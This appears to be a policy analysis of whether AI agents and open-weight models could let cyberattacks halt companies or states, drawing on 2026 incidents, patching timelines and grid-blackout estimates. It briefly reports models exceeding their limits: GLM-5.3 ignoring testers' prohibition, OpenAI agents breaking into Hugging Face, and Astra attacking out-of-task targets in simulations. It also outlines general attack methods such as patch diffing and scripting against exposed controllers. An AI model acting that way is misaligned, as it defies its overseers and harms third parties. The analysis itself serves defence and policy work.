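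Conti went further in 2022 by attacking a state. It demanded $10 million from Costa Rica, then $20 million, and urged citizens to overthrow their government. Costa Rica didn't pay, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders. Conti broke up within weeks, though it was already divided over the war in Ukraine. Fear of retaliation probably makes such attacks rarer, but these gangs either weren't afraid enough or misjudged what would provoke it.

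AI could weaken that fear. Someone running agents on a downloaded model needs fewer partners who might talk to the police than a gang does, and leaves no records with the model's developer. Agents could also attack targets that their operator would have avoided. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after the testers explicitly forbade it. Attacking a hospital against orders would be far more serious, but a cautious criminal could not assume that agents would obey.

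### States that hold access in reserve

States need open-weight models least, because the most capable states already have skilled hackers and may be able to build or steal good models. These states have also been able for years to stop foreign companies from operating, but have seldom done so outside a war.

Volt Typhoon is the best-known example. In February 2024, American cyber security agencies and their Five Eyes partners reported that this group of Chinese state hackers had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water operators, in some cases keeping access for at least five years. The group mostly used the victims' own administrative tools, so its activity was hard to tell apart from normal work. The agencies said the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and judged that the hackers were preparing to reach operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis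 or war. China denies involvement.

If the agencies are right, China had the means and the access to attack but chose to wait. An attack would have used up the access and invited retaliation, for no obvious gain in peacetime. AI agents could help a state hold such access in many more networks at once without causing any more stoppages that year.

The danger would then be concentrated in time. A government might leave a thousand foreign networks alone for ten years, then try to disrupt all of them in the first week of a war. An average yearly risk would understate the danger in wartime, and a quiet year would be weak evidence that the danger was small. Russia's behaviour towards Ukraine fits this pattern. In December 2023, during the war, Russian hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million customers, many of them for days.

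States are already trying out agents. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. It does not report that any of the organisations stopped working. Booz Allen sells cyber security services to the American government and wants it to invest more, so the company may overstate the urgency.

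North Korea is an exception to most of this. It steals to fund itself, as a gang does, but its hackers have little to fear from the police. The American and British governments blamed it for WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. A poor and already isolated state probably has less to lose from a reckless attack and would benefit more from a free model.

### People with a cause, and models with none

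Political hackers often want to cause disruption and welcome publicity, but they have usually lacked skill. Most of their attacks flood a website with traffic until it fails for a few hours, which is level 2 at most. In January 2024, a pro-Russian group got into the controls of a water system in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a tank overflow. The town's staff switched to manual operation.

Some ideological groups achieve much more than others. In July 2025, two groups opposed to the Russian and Belarusian governments attacked Aeroflot, which cancelled dozens of flights. They claimed to have spent a year inside its network. AI agents might let groups do such patient work with less labor, so ideological groups could gain more from open models than anyone else. Such groups are hard to count, partly because some are fronts for states. For example, security researchers have linked the group behind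 the Muleshoe attack to Russian military intelligence.

AI models could also attack without any of these motives, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026 AISI reported that Astra, with its safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its task in more than a quarter of simulated runs. Such a model could cause a stoppage by accident, for example by disabling a server that is in its way. This risk exists even if a model is never released to the public, because the developers' own tests caused the known accidents. But an accidental attack is less likely than a ransomware attack to cause a long stoppage, because it isn't designed to hit the systems that keep a company running.

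### Whether one willing attacker is enough

A sceptic can argue that people with access to a capability won't use it to attack unless they have a motive. Many people could derail a train or poison a reservoir, and hardly anyone does. States have for years been able to halt foreign companies' operations, and Volt Typhoon suggests that they can hold back for a long time.

The usual answer is that when many groups have access, only one has to be willing to attack. As an invented example, suppose each group able to attempt a level 4 attack has a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* such groups, the chance that at least one tries that year is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

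| Groups with the capability | Chance that at least one tries in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

The sceptic's argument is convincing if ten cautious states have the capability, but very weak if ten thousand groups do. Open-weight release could move the world from the top of the table towards the bottom even if nobody became more malicious.

But the groups' decisions aren't really independent, because a harsh response to one attack may deter the rest and a large ransom may encourage them. A willing attacker may also fail. The people who gain access last are probably less skilled and less patient than those who had it first, so more of their attempts should fail.

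The objection therefore matters more at some levels of effect than at others. At level 3 it has little force, because thousands of extortion cases a year show that the motive exists, and models good enough for simple intrusions are already free. At level 4, REvil and NotPetya show that both criminals and states have been willing to launch such attacks, but they have rarely done so, and the spread of open models could make the attacks much more common. At level 5, the actors most likely to succeed are a few powerful states, which can expect retaliation and probably don't need open models. Their decisions would depend much more on whether they were at war than on new open models from companies such as Z.ai.

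## Whether defenders can close the gaps in time

Attackers can't exploit a flaw that the software's owner has already fixed. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and sometimes get better ones first, so AI could make software safer. But the outcome depends a lot on how quickly people install fixes, and AI has sped that up far less than the search for flaws.

### From discovery to installation

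A vulnerability normally goes through four stages before it stops being a danger. Someone discovers it, someone reports it to the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, and users install the patch.

AI has sped up discovery the most. In August 2026 American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, that people had missed for more than a decade, according to Antena 3. Defenders can start repairing a flaw once they find it, but attackers can run the same kind of search, and any flaw they find first becomes a zero-day.

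Only defenders have to deal with flaw reports. A model can help by confirming that a flaw is real and describing it clearly to the software's maker, but it can also produce more reports than anyone has time to read. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 he ended the project's cash rewards for reported flaws because worthless AI-written reports were taking up too much of his team's time. He had earlier credited AI tools with finding dozens of real bugs.

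A model can also draft the patch and tests for it, but someone still has to check that the patch removes the flaw and doesn't break anything else.

Installing the patch is usually the slowest stage, and AI helps least there. A company has to find every machine that runs the software, test the patch, and agree on when to restart systems that people are using. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and CISA (the American civilian cyber security agency) told organisations to patch the PHP flaws immediately or take the affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA itself was apparently still dealing with the consequences of those patches on 17 November, 27 days later.

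### Why a patch also informs attackers

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. If an update adds a line that rejects usernames longer than 64 characters, an attacker who compares the two versions can guess that longer names did something harmful in the old one, then try them on machines without the update. Anyone can read the changed lines of open-source software. For other products, attackers have to compare the finished program files, which is tedious and used to take a specialist. The exploit_agent program that Google found in November was doing this sort of work around the clock.

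The maker can't solve this by keeping quiet about what a patch repairs. Attackers could still compare the old and new versions, and customers wouldn't know the update was urgent.

An organisation is exposed from the day attackers begin exploiting a vulnerability until the day it installs the patch, and is not exposed if it patches first. An organisation that patches 30 days after disclosure is exposed for 19 days if exploitation begins on day 11, but is not exposed if exploitation begins on day 30.

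| Organisation patches after | Exposure if exploitation begins after 30 days | Exposure if it begins after 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | none |
| 30 days | none | 19 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 49 days |
| 180 days | 150 days | 169 days |

Faster exploitation makes the most difference to fairly careful organisations, such as those that patch monthly, because slower ones were already exposed. If an exploit used to take a month to appear, a company that took six months to patch was already exposed for five months.

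In practice, the time between disclosure and exploitation varies. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, found that nearly a third of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2025 were under attack on or before the day they were disclosed. Even weekly patching comes too late for those flaws. But an unpatched machine doesn't always lead to a break-in, because an attacker still has to find it and get something useful from it.

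### Bridgewater's figures

In *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, Attar and Habib (2026) of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates reported in November that the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its exploitation had fallen from 30 days to 11. They also found that the number of exploited zero-days had roughly doubled since the first open models with serious hacking skills came out.

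Bridgewater, an investment fund, did this analysis itself, using public disclosures, press reports and company filings. It manages money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. This gives it a good reason to get the estimate right, but it may also hold investments that gain when others become alarmed.

Bridgewater's count comes from CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, so the catalogue can't independently confirm it. CISA lists a flaw when it has reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. The catalogue doesn't mark which flaws were zero-days, so an analyst has to compare exploit and patch dates to identify them. CISA was already adding more entries each year before the open models of summer 2026, with 186 in 2024 and about 245 in 2025.

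Other trackers suggest that much of the fall in time to exploitation came earlier. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average at 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023, well before AI agents could build serious exploits. The British NCSC also described the time as "days" in May 2025. Either Bridgewater is counting a different set of flaws, or its starting figure of a month is out of date.

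Counts of zero-days also vary a lot from year to year. Google counted just over 60 exploited zero-days in 2022, nearly 100 in 2023 and 75 in 2024. A doubling would be larger than these changes, but not by much. These counts don't cover the second half of 2026, so they can't confirm or refute the doubling.

Better detection probably explains part of the rise. Defenders now have AI tools that read logs, and many more people are looking for signs of AI attacks. After a vendor publishes a patch, defenders can search old records and find that someone was using the flaw before the patch came out. The flaw is then counted as a zero-day instead of an n-day, even if attackers are no more active than before.

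The 11-day average could also be too low because the slower exploits of recent flaws haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 3, 17 and 70 days after disclosure. The true average is 30 days, but an analyst who counts 20 days after disclosure sees only the first two and gets an average of 10. Bridgewater says it adjusted its history of incidents for delays in reporting, but that is a different problem from exploits that haven't happened yet.

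The timing alone also doesn't show that open models caused the rise in zero-days. Antena 3 reports little evidence that ordinary hackers are using AI to exploit zero-days on a large scale, and Attar and Habib think attackers mostly still keep a person involved. A few states or skilled gangs may account for much of the increase. Attackers are probably getting faster, but Bridgewater's exact figures are much less certain, and AI's share of the change is unknown.

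### What defenders have on their side

Developers have tried to let defenders use the best models first. Through Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, trusted partners use frontier models to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers have comparable models. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind. Attar and Habib credit these efforts with a record number of discovered flaws, and report a surge in submissions to the public register of known vulnerabilities. This is progress, although each repaired flaw also gives users another patch to install.

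The interval between Glasswing's launch and the release of capable open models in the summer has been called a "one-time gift". Calling it one-time seems too pessimistic, because OpenAI is also limiting access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions, which gives defenders another few months to find the flaws that only the newest models can detect. But a window of four to seven months, AISI's estimate of the delay for open models, is short for an organisation that needs half a year to install a patch.

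The makers of closed products also have the source code, design documents and tests. Outsiders have to work from the finished program, which lacks most of the names and comments that explain the code. Defenders of open-source software don't have this advantage, because attackers can give the same code to their models.

Defenders need to write each patch only once. A flaw in a browser may affect a billion people, but one patch can protect all of them, and many programs now install updates automatically. Cloud providers patch their own servers, so their customers don't have to do anything. Once a flaw is patched, an attacker who spent months preparing to use it must start again.

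The usual reply is that defenders have to repair every dangerous flaw while attackers need only one. Suppose a product has 100 dangerous flaws, and defenders have a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, while attackers have a 10% chance of finding each one. If the two searches are independent, the chance that defenders miss a given flaw and attackers find it is 1%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 flaws is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding and repairing each flaw, it falls to about 10%.

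The reply is arithmetically correct, but it overstates the defenders' disadvantage. The searches probably aren't independent. Attackers who use a similar or weaker model will mostly find the same flaws that defenders found months earlier, so their real chance should be lower than the arithmetic implies. One flaw is also often not enough, since an attacker may need a second to escape a browser's sandbox and a third to move further into the network.

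### What holds them back

These advantages do little for a system that nobody supports. If the maker has gone out of business or stopped issuing updates, discovering a flaw helps only attackers, and the owner has to replace the system or disconnect it from the network. Owners can't rely on exceptions like Microsoft's May 2017 patch for Windows XP, which came three years after support had ended and only once the WannaCry ransomware was spreading.

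Volunteers and non-profit groups with little money maintain much of the software that the internet runs on. A large company can assign a hundred engineers to a hundred new reports, but a volunteer with a job may have only a few evenings a week to work through them. Attar and Habib consider the lack of support for these maintainers the main gap in government policy. Japan has allocated ¥10 billion (about $63 million) to cyber defence, and South Korea has introduced legislation to require companies to appoint executive-level security chiefs, but neither measure does much to help the maintainers.

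Organisations also install patches slowly for ordinary reasons. The people who know an old system may have left, a hospital may have no quiet hour for a restart, and a manager may see no benefit in paying to prevent something that hasn't happened. The autumn attackers mostly relied on this kind of neglect. Using AI to find more flaws won't help a company that hasn't installed last year's patches.

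Meanwhile, programmers keep adding flaws. They now use AI to write far more code, so the total number of flaws can grow even if the code gets better. If AI-written code has 20% fewer flaws per line but a company writes twice as much code, it adds 1.6 times as many flaws as before. Software makers can have models check new code before release, so this problem is easier to fix than the others.

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told the Financial Times that defenders can win but won't. That may be too gloomy about browsers and large cloud services, whose makers have money, source code and the means to update everyone quickly. He is probably right about old equipment and small firms, at least over a period of months. So the third premise of the headlines' argument, that defenders won't close the gaps in time, is likely true for many organisations, though they aren't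 usually the ones whose failure would stop a country.

### The outages of November 2026

Over six days in November, Microsoft's email, American air traffic, the country's largest bank and an NSA network all failed. Axios reported, according to the Greek business site ot.gr, that most of the recent disruptions seemed to come from companies and governments trying to protect themselves against future attacks. The organisations' own accounts support this for only one of the four failures.

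Microsoft 365, which includes email, documents and the Teams chat program, failed on 12 November. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect affected the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft began rolling out the change containing the defect in July, and that the change ran for more than three months without trouble. Then three ordinary events coincided: some servers were offline for planned maintenance, Teams traffic moved to the same gateways, and North America reached its busiest hours.

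As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, which then overloaded. At worst, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and return it to use. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). It affected users in more than 70 countries, including hundreds of British hospitals and clinics, some of which cancelled operations or went back to paper.

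Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and any role for AI. According to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*, the company did not immediately explain the purpose of the original network fix. But a defect that had existed for three months is poor evidence of a rush to patch in November. The outage was level 2 at an enormous number of organisations. Some hospitals came closer to level 3, but most affected organisations could keep working without email.

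The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the network became unstable at 17 of 22 regional control centres. Some radar and radio kept working, and controllers safely landed the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air. Counts of that day's cancellations range from about 9,100 to 12,500, and airlines cancelled over 4,000 more the day after, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands of US flights cancelled, delayed as air travel system recovers*.

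A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing old copper lines with fibre. A router it had just installed in El Dorado, Arkansas, flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overwhelmed 25-year-old routers elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). The FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, said the agency thought it had disabled the function responsible. As of 17 November, the FAA had not determined the root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026). Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* reports that 68 earlier installations had gone well. The installation was part of long-running modernisation work, not an urgent security repair. The outage was level 4 because nearly a whole sector stopped at once,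 though only for an afternoon and evening.

On 16 November JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions. The bank blamed a software bug and said there was no evidence of an attack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Some customers said they couldn't use their cash cards, and people at other banks had delays sending money to Chase accounts. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the fault to software the bank had released earlier that day. Neither the bank nor the official described the release as a security patch or as rushed. Transactions were back to normal by evening, so this outage is level 2.

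The NSA's failure on 17 November is the one that fits the theory. NSANet, the internal network its staff use to share classified information, went down, and the agency closed its headquarters to most employees that night. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems had not come back as expected after the PHP patches. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites an unnamed source who confirmed this. The NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", which may also be true, because an agency can schedule an urgent repair. According to Matishak's later report, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026), the disruption lasted three days and intelligence operations continued. It was level 2 because the agency's main work went on.

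| Outage | Cause given | Hurried security update? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect from a change begun in July, exposed by heavy load | No sign of one | 2, at very many organisations |
| US flights | New router during a planned upgrade, root cause unknown | No | 4, for under five hours |
| Chase | Software released the same day | Unknown | 2 |
| NSA network | Systems failed to restart after PHP patches | Probably | 2 |

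American officials also blamed hurried updates for the Microsoft and FAA failures, but the detailed accounts don't support this. There is no evidence that attackers caused any of the four failures. Microsoft and the government seem unlikely to be hiding an attack, since Microsoft published a 15-page account of its failure and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked the FBI to help examine the Arkansas router.

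### How defence causes disruption

In June the NSA signed the Five Eyes warning, which advised organisations to patch faster. In November, patching disrupted one of the NSA's own networks. Patching can easily cause disruption, because a patch may change something that another program relies on, or a server that has run for years may fail to restart for an unrelated reason. An American intelligence official told CBS News that the volume and speed of changes can overwhelm ageing equipment.

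Defenders can also cause outages themselves, sometimes deliberately. The October advice to take unpatched PHP systems offline was reasonable, but a company that followed it would have lost any service that ran on them. JLR and Colonial Pipeline shut down systems after attackers had already got in. A supplier that updates all its customers at once can also disrupt many of them with a single mistake, as CrowdStrike did in 2024.

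Finding more flaws could cause more outages even if attackers did nothing, because fixing them means installing more updates, and any update can interrupt a service. As an invented example, suppose a large organisation installs 1,000 updates a year and each has a 0.1% chance of interrupting a service. It should expect one interruption a year. If AI triples the number of updates, and hurried testing doubles the chance that each one goes wrong, the organisation should expect six.

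Testing each patch for longer would also leave the organisation exposed for longer. Installing the patch on a few machines first is a sensible compromise, although the last machines stay vulnerable until the rollout finishes.

Accidents of this kind are usually easier to repair than attacks, because the data is intact and nobody is working against the engineers. The four November failures lasted between a few hours and three days, while JLR built no cars for about five weeks. Self-inflicted outages also don't count towards a forecast that attackers will use AI to take down businesses. But they may help attackers, since an organisation that has just had a bad update will probably be slower to install the next one. After the ground stop, the FAA stopped installing new routers, switched off those it had already installed, and went back to the 25-year-old ones.

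## From a break-in to a stopped business or state

An intruder who gets past the defenders still has to stop the victim's work. That is fairly easy when the work depends on ordinary computers, because someone who controls the network can encrypt every file on it. It is harder when the work depends on physical equipment such as pumps and furnaces, and much harder when the intruder has to stop hundreds of separate organisations at the same time. The premise that enough break-ins lead to stoppages is therefore fairly safe for single companies but weak for whole countries.

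### What an intruder needs besides access

Most industrial plants run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. Engineers program each PLC for its own plant, so a number in its memory may represent a tank's level at one site and a fan's speed at another. An intruder who changes the number without knowing what it represents might set off an alarm, stop the plant or have no effect. The intruder has to know that particular plant to overflow a tank while the operators' screens still look normal.

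Stopping a plant takes less knowledge than damaging it, partly because plants have separate safety controllers that shut equipment down when pressure or temperature leaves a safe range. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their program unexpectedly shut the plant down, which may have prevented a major accident, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis. The shutdown would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to stop production.

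Staff can often keep a process going by hand. In December 2015 Russian hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers manually and restored supply within one to six hours. Manual operation works only if a company still has people who know how to do it, and some modern plants can't run without their computers.

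A company with clean backups of its files and PLC programs can rebuild much faster, unless the intruder destroyed the backups first. But backups can't replace a wrecked transformer, and a new large one can take more than a year to arrive.

### Attacks on physical equipment in 2026

On 19 August 2026 five American agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, warned of "an active threat" to Siemens S7 controllers, which factories, waterworks and energy companies use. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that the attackers use internet scanning services to find controllers that anyone can reach online. They use an AI model to help write scripts with snap7, a free library for communicating with these controllers, and disguise the scripts as monitoring tools. On a poorly protected controller, such a script can read and change the memory, settings and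 control program.

The agencies reported searching and testing by the attackers, who also read and wrote some data. They judged that the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. They listed halted processes, damaged equipment and safety incidents only as possible results, and did not name the attackers or any plant that had stopped. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mostly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

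Hackers linked to Iran have disrupted American infrastructure. In an April advisory summarised by the blog Secure IoT Office (2026), six agencies described attacks since at least March on exposed Rockwell controllers in American water and energy systems. The agencies attributed them to CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and confirmed that the attacks had disrupted operations and caused financial losses at several victims. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that hackers attacked 30 community water systems in Minnesota in July, with signs of Iranian involvement.

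The effects on the public were small. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, where officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. These effects are level 2 at most. She also notes that the device in the August warning had played a key role in the water attacks, so a connection is plausible, but this doesn't show that an AI-written script changed any town's water pressure.

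In a more serious case, The Telegraph reported that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and shut it down for four days, without affecting the country's wider supply. If the report is right, the attack was level 3 for the plant but level 0 for electricity users. But as Sabin points out, even the type of plant was still unknown in late August, and the report does not establish that AI played a part.

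The attacks on supermarket freezers did more visible damage. In mid-October, hackers warmed the fridges and freezers in about 350 to 700 French shops, and some units caught fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. Cybernews' *Refrigerator hacks in Europe* reports that hackers did the same in at least eight countries on the night before 2 November. They set some freezers to 50°C and switched others to defrost. Khaleej Times' *Hackers target supermarket freezers as Europe moves to prevent further attacks* (2026) reports that 23 shops of the Swedish chain ICA and 15 Carrefour shops in Belgium were affected.

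The confirmed result was tons of spoiled food, worth millions of euros. Most of the shops could presumably keep selling everything else, so this was level 2 at several hundred shops. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* mentions fears for refrigerated medicines, but no official has confirmed an attack on a hospital's or pharmacy's refrigeration. The Pentagon suspects hackers also caused freezer failures at American military shops in August, but investigators have not linked those failures to the European attacks.

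Nobody knows who attacked the freezers, and The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports no evidence that AI was involved. The attackers may not have needed AI. Many of the controllers were old models from the Danish company Danfoss that no longer received updates, and some had default passwords. Anyone who logs in can change the temperature on a web page, so an attacker needs almost no knowledge of refrigeration.

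The warning from France came too late for many shops elsewhere. According to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*, Sabcobel, a Belgian company that runs refrigeration for the supermarket chain Delhaize, had been trying for weeks to protect its customers, but the units needed physical changes. The security company Forescout had counted nearly 13,000 refrigeration services exposed to the internet in 99 countries.

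### How much expertise a model can replace

Robert Lee of Dragos argues that language models make attacks on operational technology possible for more people. Such attacks used to require specialists and long preparation, but a model can now read the equipment's documentation and help look for weak points. According to Adevărul, Lee also thinks the Russian groups that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 could feed what they have collected over the years into a model and attack on a larger scale. He considers it safe to predict that attacks on operational technology will kill people.

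Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, described the same change. He told Sabin that attackers once had to get hold of a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it. A model that has read the manuals saves them much of that work. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but the August advisory also described AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required".

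But a controller's manual doesn't cover what a particular plant has connected to the controller. To learn that, an attacker needs the plant's drawings and programs, which engineers often keep on office computers. An agent that has taken over the office network could find them and work out what each number in the controller's memory means. Models are therefore likely to help most with crude stoppages and somewhat less with carefully designed damage.

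Lee nevertheless objects to scenarios in which an AI causes a catastrophe entirely by itself. He thinks they distract people from attacks that human hackers are already carrying out, and that the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but bigger than most realise. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argues by contrast that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from beginning to end could be a "superweapon" that causes harm comparable to nuclear weapons.

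The evidence from 2026 fits Lee's view better. The known attacks on physical equipment used simple methods and did local damage, and the attackers were probably people. But his objection is about where attention should go, not whether an autonomous attack is possible. A model has already taken over AISI's simulated industrial site, though the site had no defenders. The comparison with nuclear weapons would require evidence that AI could disable a whole country, not just one plant.

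### GovAI's week without power

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a catastrophic attack costing $100 billion would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is $1,000 per person, or about $143 per person per day.

GovAI estimates that its scenario would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough check against the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar figure. If each of the 225,000 customers who lost power represents two people and the average outage lasted three hours, Ukrainians lost 1.35 million person-hours of power. GovAI's scenario comes to 16.8 billion, about 12,000 times as many.

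The conclusion depends heavily on the cost per person. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports that Dragos and the consultancy Brattle estimate an attack that cuts off 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day. Assuming two people per customer, that is about $195 per person per day, not far above GovAI's figure.

The insurance market Lloyd's assumed much higher costs in a 2015 scenario. Fortune (2015) reported that in this scenario, hackers disable 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States, causing a blackout of about four days and a loss of $243 billion. Lloyd's assumed that 93 million people would lose power, so the loss is about $650 per person per day. At that rate, less than a quarter of the disruption in GovAI's scenario would cost $100 billion. Lloyd's counted indirect losses, so the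 two figures may not measure the same thing, but a $100 billion attack looks considerably easier using Lloyd's figures.

GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, which engineers would have to replace before power returned. Or they could start a cascade, in which the failure of some lines or generators overloads others until much of the grid shuts down. Cascades can begin with small faults. In August 2003, a cascade that started in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people, but most had it back within two days. To make a blackout from a cascade last a week, attackers would have to keep interfering while operators tried to restart the grid.

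GovAI found no single technical skill that attackers lack on either route. The main obstacle is organising many different kinds of work against dozens to hundreds of targets. The states most likely to manage this may already be able to do so, and fear of retaliation holds them back outside an active conflict. It is therefore unclear how help from AI would change the risk from them. AI good enough to let less skilled groups do the same would probably be more dangerous in other fields.

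GovAI's summary gives no probability for the attack, but it calls $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier". At the same cost per person per day, an attack of that size would leave 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. It would require fewer simultaneous break-ins and less sustained effort. GovAI suggests that AI developers use this smaller scenario when deciding which capabilities should trigger extra precautions.

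States also have a political reason to prefer smaller attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a state that wants to cut off power to about a million American customers, enough to hurt the economy and public confidence but not enough to make retaliation certain. The experts interviewed for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) also thought the threat of retaliation deterred states, though they worried about accidental escalation. A government planning a limited blackout might cause a larger one by mistake.

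These are judgements about something that has never happened, and specialists disagree about them. When Carnegie Mellon University researchers asked 18 grid security experts about four kinds of attack, the answers varied widely on both likelihood and impact.

### Many utilities, shared suppliers

The American grid is hard to stop as a whole because it has so many parts. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, counts three separate grids and 101 regional authorities that balance supply and demand. The Council on Foreign Relations counts about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations. The utilities use different equipment and passwords, so an intruder in one usually has to start again at the next. But spreading generation over more and smaller sites also gives an attacker more targets to disrupt, according to Stockton (2025) in *Surfing the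 Wave*.

Dividing the grid among many companies probably makes each utility easier to break into, while making it harder to black out a region by breaking into a few of them. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the grid's fragmented regulation as a weakness. A senior energy official told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that some small utilities have a single IT worker.

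Shared software has the opposite effect, because one flaw can affect organisations that have nothing else in common. Competing supermarkets lost food on the same night because they had bought similar controllers.

The extreme case is a self-spreading worm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), also for GovAI, estimates that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, the two major worms of 2017, could have caused about $100 billion in damage. The real WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine.

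In their view, the main bottleneck for a destructive worm is an "elite exploit", one that spreads without any user clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control, and works against widely used software. The other steps are much easier. A worm and a blackout could cause the same $100 billion in damage, but the worm needs only one such exploit, while the blackout needs dozens to hundreds of coordinated attacks. Models are improving quickly at building exploits, so the worm looks like the more likely route to level 4. Its victims would mostly lose data, which good backups can restore, and a patch would stop it spreading to updated machines.

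AI agents might also overcome fragmentation by attacking many unrelated organisations at once. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* argues that AI weakens the protection that comes from having many separate utilities. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals can profit even from a low success rate when attempts are cheap enough. An attack on the grid might not need a high success rate either, since in the Lloyd's scenario only 10% of the targeted generators had to fail.

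Agents do remove much of the need for labour. But causing a regional blackout requires enough of the right break-ins to succeed on the same day, whereas a thief can use whichever ones happen to succeed. The attackers must therefore keep their access to the early victims hidden while they work on the rest. If they are inside 100 utilities, and each utility has a 2% chance of discovering them in any month, the chance that none discovers them for six months is 0.98^600, or about one in 180,000.

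The plan could survive the discovery of one break-in. Volt Typhoon kept some of its access for years, and agents could write different tools for every victim, so finding the tools used on one would not help the others much. But a utility that finds an intruder will probably warn other utilities, and the attackers then have to act early or risk losing access.

Recovery works against them too. If attackers stop organisations at a steady rate, the average number stopped at any moment is the number of stoppages per day times the days each one lasts:

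| New stoppages per day | Recovery in 6 hours | Recovery in 2 days | Recovery in 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 20 | 140 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 100 | 700 |

At any one time, fifty stoppages a day with quick recovery have about the same effect as one a day with slow recovery. Agents mainly increase the number of stoppages, while spare parts, backups and trained staff determine how long each lasts. Grid operators can also limit how far an outage spreads. Stockton (2026), in *Weathering the Storm*, proposes splitting a threatened grid into islands that keep running separately, so that a cascading failure can't cross from one to the next.

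So agents weaken the limit imposed by fragmentation but don't remove it. They make it much more plausible that dozens of unrelated companies stop operating in the same week. Causing a long regional blackout still requires timing, stealth and control over recovery, and there is little evidence that agents are good at these.

### From a butcher's shop to a state

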